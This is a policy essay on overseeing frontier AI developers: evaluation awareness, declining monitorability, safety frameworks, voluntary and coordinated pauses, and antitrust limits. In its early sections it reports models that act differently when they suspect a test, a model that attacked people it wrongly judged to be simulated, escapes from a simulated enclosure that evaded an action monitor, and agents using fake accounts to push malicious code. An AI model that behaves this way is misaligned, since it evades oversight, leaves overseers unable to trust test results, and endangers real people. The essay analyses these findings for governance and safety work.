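Most safety evidence about a model comes from its behavior in tests, which is a poor guide if the model behaves differently elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become very common. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites AISI's latest research as finding that Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

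That figure can overstate the problem, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed as a result. The model might have been more careful than usual, or less careful because it thought nothing was at stake.

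Mythos 5 seems to have been less careful in AISI's July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

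A good test result is harder to interpret than a bad one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether those models had improved or had noticed they were being tested. If two expert teams with privileged access can't settle this, a regulator reading a summary is unlikely to.

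A developer can also watch a model while it works, commonly by having a second AI system read its actions and the reasoning it writes out. This catches some of what tests miss. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

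AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

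The remaining difficulty is measuring how capable a model is. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it can't do some dangerous thing, and that argument requires an upper limit on its abilities. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

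Testing AI on long tasks is expensive. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so it has to pay people to do the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Much of AI research also has no answer key, so a person has to judge each attempt and testers can't run thousands of them overnight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

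Errors can also make models look more dangerous than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures on how AI performs in real work. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice, and officials who relied on them could stop a model that posed little threat.

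### What a passed test shows

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a weaker test. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous in some way that a safety test is designed to detect. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test catches 40 of the dangerous ones and lets 10 through. It also clears 855 of the safe ones. So 865 models pass, of which 10 are dangerous, and the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is 10/865, or about 1.2%. Written as probabilities, this is Bayes' theorem:

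(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.012

Suppose instead that most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, so the test catches only 20% of them. Forty get through instead of 10, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 40/895, or about 4.5%. If the test caught only 10% of dangerous models, it would flag dangerous and safe models at the same rate, and passing it would be no evidence of safety.

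| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |

The developer's report could look the same in every row, because the model passed in each case. A reader needs the detection rate to know which row applies, and testers can estimate it only by trying the test on models they already know are dangerous. Readers can't work it out from AISI's 96% either, because a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily hide anything. The detection rate is roughly what cheema wants Anthropic to estimate.

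Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, a model that passed both would have about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. But a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next, in which case passing the second adds almost no evidence of safety. Other kinds of evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of its ordinary use, would probably be more informative than another test.

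### Who should have to prove what?

Requiring approval first puts the burden of proof on the developer, while letting it continue until someone intervenes puts the burden on the authority.

Part of the argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the company knows the most and can run any test it likes. It also profits from going on, while people outside the company would bear much of the harm if it was wrong. And a delay can be reversed, unlike some harms.

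Counting doubt against the developer also gives it a reason to pay for better tests and to build models that people can check. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A company that had to prove its model was safe would find a model that hides its reasoning much less attractive.

The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a general-purpose system safe in every use. If the law required such proof, every developer would fail and officials would choose which ones to excuse, which would give a great deal of power to a government that may have favourites. Stopping also does harm, as the network defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June pointed out. In May, before its December findings, AISI also concluded in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing oversight techniques largely worked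 well for the systems of the day, although their foundations were likely to erode. It based this conclusion on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review.

The invented example also partly supports this side. Even the better test flags 95 safe models along with the 40 dangerous ones, so about 70% of the models it flags are safe. A weak test leaves the estimated risk roughly where it was rather than raising it, so the decision depends on how much risk people assumed in the first place. With the weak test, somebody who started at 0.1% would end at about 0.09%, and somebody who started at 30% would end at about 28%. They would still disagree almost completely after seeing the same result. An authority that stops a company because it also started at 30% is enforcing a guess, though an authority that lets the company continue is relying on one too.

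These objections are strong against a duty to prove safety but much weaker against a duty to produce evidence. Only the developer can say how long it tested a model, who else had access and what its staff used the model for, and it can do so without proving that nothing will ever go wrong. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

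It therefore seems reasonable to split the burden of proof. The developer would have to produce a specified body of evidence, and an authority could stop it if it didn't. Once the developer had produced that evidence, the authority could stop it only by explaining why the evidence was inadequate. For the few activities where a mistake could be enormous and permanent, there is a good case for also making the developer persuade the authority that the evidence is adequate, because waiting would do little harm by comparison.

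### Signs that an outsider could check

An official who can't judge whether a model is safe can still check whether the developer has done the work needed to find out. None of the following signs proves that a model is dangerous, and a careful company might show one of them for an innocent reason. Several together would justify a halt until the developer had done the missing work.

Too little testing time is the simplest problem to check for, because it mostly depends on dates. An outsider can ask when testers received the version that the company meant to use, when it went into use, and whether they finished their planned tests. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a few days can matter. Wijk and colleagues originally had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a more complete set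 of transcripts. They discovered only on the third visit that they had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the agents' messages.

A lack of outside access is also easy to spot when no outsider has tested the model. Partial access is harder to judge. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions were important. Readers therefore know that METR saw the evidence, but they can't check its reasoning.

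Testers also need facts that they can't learn by testing the finished model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions when it evaluated GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. If a developer refuses to answer such questions, its test results are weaker evidence.

An outsider can find untested internal use by comparing the date when staff first got a model with the dates of its safety tests. If the model was writing code or running experiments before anyone had tested it for sabotage or checked the monitoring, the safety evidence came after the risk had begun. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. Tests that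 begin shortly before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

A failure is unexplained if the developer has no cause for it that others can check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says independent researchers looking for a cause would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. OpenAI provided much of what they would need by sharing about 1,300 transcripts. But its own report on the attack omits the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, and the outside investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. Until someone explains why a model misbehaved, the developer can't be confident that its fix addressed the cause.

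Even a long list of completed tests doesn't amount to a safety case. In its August risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Someone who reads about AISI's 96% for a later model can therefore see which part of the argument to question. If a developer has published only test scores, an outsider can't tell which of its conclusions a new finding should change.

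## Can developers be relied on to stop themselves?

In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to holding back a model if certain findings emerge. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, did so in May 2024.

The three companies follow a similar procedure. Each names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. When a model reaches the company's threshold for one of these abilities, or staff can't rule out that it has, the company checks whether its safeguards are strong enough and a senior person decides whether to continue. The companies differ mainly in how firmly they promise to stop and in who can overrule the decision to continue or stop.

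### From a promise to stop to a duty to explain

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in 2023, Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

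In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that general commitment. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has instead published risk reports that describe the dangers of its models and explain why it is continuing to develop and release them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that the company can say in a report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

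Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. I think both are right about different things. Outsiders can now read more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they have less to hold the company to.

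Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the risk reports and adds rules on outside review and governance, along with an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. It was the fourth revision in less than five months, according to the version list on Anthropic's website.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. Training would therefore have to pause only at the Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the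 chief executive or a deputy, who decides. The board can reverse the decision.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set simpler limits than the 2025 revision. OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place, or further develop one that scored above "high". The 2023 version also tracked persuasion as a danger, which the 2025 revision dropped.

Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its internal approval rules. In 2024 it said it would pause further development or deployment, or take extra precautions such as more precise tests, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 revision requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. In September 2025 the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly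 speed up AI research.

### Who inside the company can say no?

Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Its strongest power is choosing directors, since Anthropic designed it to pick a majority of the board. Its power over particular models is narrower. According to GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on a marginal risk assessment, which is an argument about how much danger the model adds to what already exists. Refusing approval would presumably hold up that decision.

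In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It also promised the Trust regular briefings. The Trust can also comment publicly, as it does at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would be able to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. At Google DeepMind, the councils that approve safety cases consist of the company's own people.

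None of these bodies appears to have publicly overruled its company's management to stop a release or a training run. The companies or their chief executives announced the publicly known pauses, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's training pause after the attack on Hugging Face. The vetoes may still have an effect, because a committee could refuse in private, and an executive who expects a refusal may never ask for approval.

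A veto also has little effect if staff and investors won't accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, its outcome may discourage directors from blocking a release.

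### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The fullest recent example of a developer restraining itself is the set of measures Amodei announced on 30 November, which included the six-week delay to pretraining. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

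Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. The company can still use the models itself.

The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research partly covers that gap, and Amodei said the period might grow.

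According to Constantin, Anthropic had also taken dozens of technical staff off its main capability teams in recent months and put them to work on alignment, security or safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior leads. A reader of StanislavKrym's post on the delay argued that such moves require sacrifice, so the announcement amounts to more than a delay. A reorganisation of that size would also be hard to fake in front of the company's own employees.

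Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

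The AI Futures Project gives a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The group forecasts AI progress with a simulation based on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A company that learns to train the same model with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute with the same chips. The group estimates how much effective compute would be needed to build an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

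In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. They judge a policy by how far it delays milestones like this one.

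Research continues during the training delay, which is why the delay has so little effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. A 42-day delay would then lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half, days of research at the current pace. If the next model made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days. The result therefore depends heavily on how much better the delayed model would be at research.

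A shorter wait can delay progress more if it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. For much the same reason, they say, the effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

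In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had already compared Amodei's approach to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing down when the only safe choice is to stop.

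These forecasts measure time gained, but Amodei said the training delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of good security work could prevent a theft even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. But in September, Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On either group's figures, Anthropic's voluntary measures would gain far less time than that.

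### The case for leaving it to the developer

A developer usually has the evidence first and can act on it within hours. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before any outside body could have organised one. A company can also stop because its staff are uneasy, without having to prove anything to a court. It can stop training or internal use, which an authority may not know about.

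Amodei also argues that competition for recruits can encourage responsible practices. Many people join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

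Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to show they fit in. He also thinks Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to stay ahead. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't.

### Where self-restraint fails

Financial pressure makes it hard to rely on developers to stop themselves. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long halt would cost it revenue and disappoint future investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

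Developers also decide whether they have met their own thresholds, which leave a lot of room for judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position on this threshold changed. In one version of its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a prospectus amendment dated the next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

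As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But a company with that much room for interpretation could choose the reading that suits it. Anthropic chose the more cautious reading for the prospectus, where misleading investors can bring legal liability.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised doubts about an earlier judgment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. By the time the review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, Anthropic had released newer models.

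Even a well-meaning developer can't respond to a problem it hasn't noticed, as happened at OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack and at Anthropic after its January incident.

A company can drop a voluntary measure as easily as it adopted it. In early September, Anthropic announced some temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

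The events of 2026 give some reason to trust developers to make short, voluntary pauses. But no developer has had to stay stopped for many months while its revenue fell and rivals caught up, so these events don't show that one would. Lifland expects decisions about blocking models to remain contested whoever makes them, given the state of the science, but still thinks giving government the power to block models would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

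### What employees can do

Employees see much of what outsiders can't, and companies compete hard to hire them. In July several OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming rapid growth in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown, Axios reported. Anthropic later said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. Reporting a specific failure is much riskier for employees than signing a petition their bosses agree with.

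Until 2024, OpenAI made it even riskier for employees to speak out by asking those who left to sign agreements not to criticise the company. They could lose their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, refused anyway. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

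Companies now offer some protection to employees who report safety problems. Anthropic's published policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, prohibits retaliation. That helps if managers want to hear about problems, but employees who distrust their managers need legal protection.

California's SB 53 gives some employees that protection. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It also may not use a contract to silence them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

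However, these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to discover a problem may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, but only for reporting a suspected violation of the law, and a dangerous decision may be legal. The European Union's rules are broader in some ways, protecting contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

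When one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's training delay was real, another replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported a fake pause to the attorney general would have a reasonable claim to protection, at least under California's general whistleblower law. Neither that law nor SB 53 would clearly protect an engineer who went to a journalist instead.

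## What part should competitors play?

The people best able to judge a developer's safety work, apart from its own staff, mostly work for its competitors. They train similar models, run similar tests and know where a company in a hurry would cut corners. But they rarely see a rival's private evidence, and the race is so close that their employers could take the lead if the rival had to stop for just several weeks.

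Competitors could join a shared pause, report a rival's weak safety work, give technical evidence to whoever decides, or sit on the deciding body. Their self-interest is easiest to manage in a shared pause, because they all stop.

### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. The developer or an outside party tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
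2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on the market and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer secures the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
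5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A particular test result triggers the pause, so nobody has to stop because of general unease about AI. However, Alaga and Schuett leave open how badly a model must fail and which other models count as "similar". A rival would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different. Alaga and Schuett also warn that companies could keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended.

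The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or an outside party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
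| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor, because the law demands it | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause, but they find a mutual auditor particularly promising. Each company would sign its own contract with the same auditor, who could tell all of them to pause when one company's model failed an evaluation. Rivals would not need to see each other's evidence. The companies might still refuse to give one auditor that much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

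Companies would still be tempted to cheat under a shared pause. A company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold the others back. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection as safeguards. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the scheme, so the case for it rests on plausibility.

### The race as a two-firm game

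A simple game shows why voluntary pausing is fragile. Two firms each choose whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives Firm A's result first, then Firm B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI labs in July 2026.

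Now suppose that any firm that continues is certain to face a penalty of 2. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Pausing is now the dominant strategy.

If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the expected penalty falls to 1. Continuing is then worth 3 if the other firm pauses and 1 if it doesn't, the same as pausing, so the firms have no reason to prefer either. If inspectors caught slightly fewer breaches, both would race again. Before any penalty, continuing always gains a firm 1 in this game, so the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1 for firms to prefer pausing. The penalty has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

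A fixed fine in a contract may be too small to deter a company from breaking the agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue instead. They also suggest that cloud providers could cut off computing power during a pause, though that would do little against a company such as Google, which owns its data centres.

The game assumes that each firm would rather continue alone than pause together, but a company that seriously feared its own next model might not. If continuing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each firm would want to pause as long as the other did. No penalty would be necessary, but a firm should pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Such firms therefore mainly need a way to check on each other.

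### Anthropic's call for a verifiable pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes a company in this second position. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Its main worry was that AI might soon design its own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems.

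According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic left those terms open and promised research on verification. It acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would do little except change which company was ahead.

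OpenAI supported a similar aim in its own essay that month. It wanted an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development when necessary.

Other replies were more sceptical. The Internet Governance Project (2026) saw the proposal as the old call for a pause with apparently more rational arguments, and pointed out that predictions of mass unemployment had not come true. That is a fair point about jobs, but it doesn't address Anthropic's concern about losing control of AI systems. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the timing, as Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days earlier at a valuation near $1 trillion. But Anthropic would have had to join the pause it proposed, which would have been an odd way to attract new investors.

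Support grew over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the staff petition "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that they did not want anyone to slow down yet.

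On 12 September Amodei went further, proposing that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace. Six days later, some of the labs' customers sued them for endorsing it.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

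The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the United States. They argue that the labs made an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding alone to slow down, or to companies asking the government for rules.

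Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, "per se", which means without considering any justification.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement that antitrust law prohibits, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and penalties, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

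Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that protects the wider public from catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if federal officials choose not to sue.

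The antitrust risk depends on the version of the scheme. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, where each company decides alone, and the most risk in a formal pausing agreement. The mutual auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. If a statute required the pause, most of the risk would disappear because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

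The European Union has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of its founding treaty. It exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a company would have to show that its pause met those conditions.

Antitrust law also makes pausing together less attractive. If expected legal costs reduced each firm's payoff from 3 to 2, a joint pause would be no better than racing. The subscribers may well lose their suit, because publicly endorsing a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the suit shows that companies can be taken to court even on such weak evidence.

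### Exemption, government convening or acting alone

Competitors currently have little official guidance on working together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The agencies said the 2000 guidelines were no longer reliable, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) gave the public until 21 May to respond.

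The responses conflict over coordination between competitors, the issue that matters most for a pause. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for specific guidance on AI safety and security work, and the Mercatus Center wanted more certainty for coordination on standards and safety testing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2026) wanted the agencies to remain highly suspicious when competitors share plans for future output and innovation. Companies could hardly arrange a pause without sharing such plans. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law could accommodate an agreed slowdown.

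New guidelines would show companies what federal officials were likely to challenge, but would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits. Congress could do both by passing an exemption. In an earlier article in Lawfare, Felstead suggested copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

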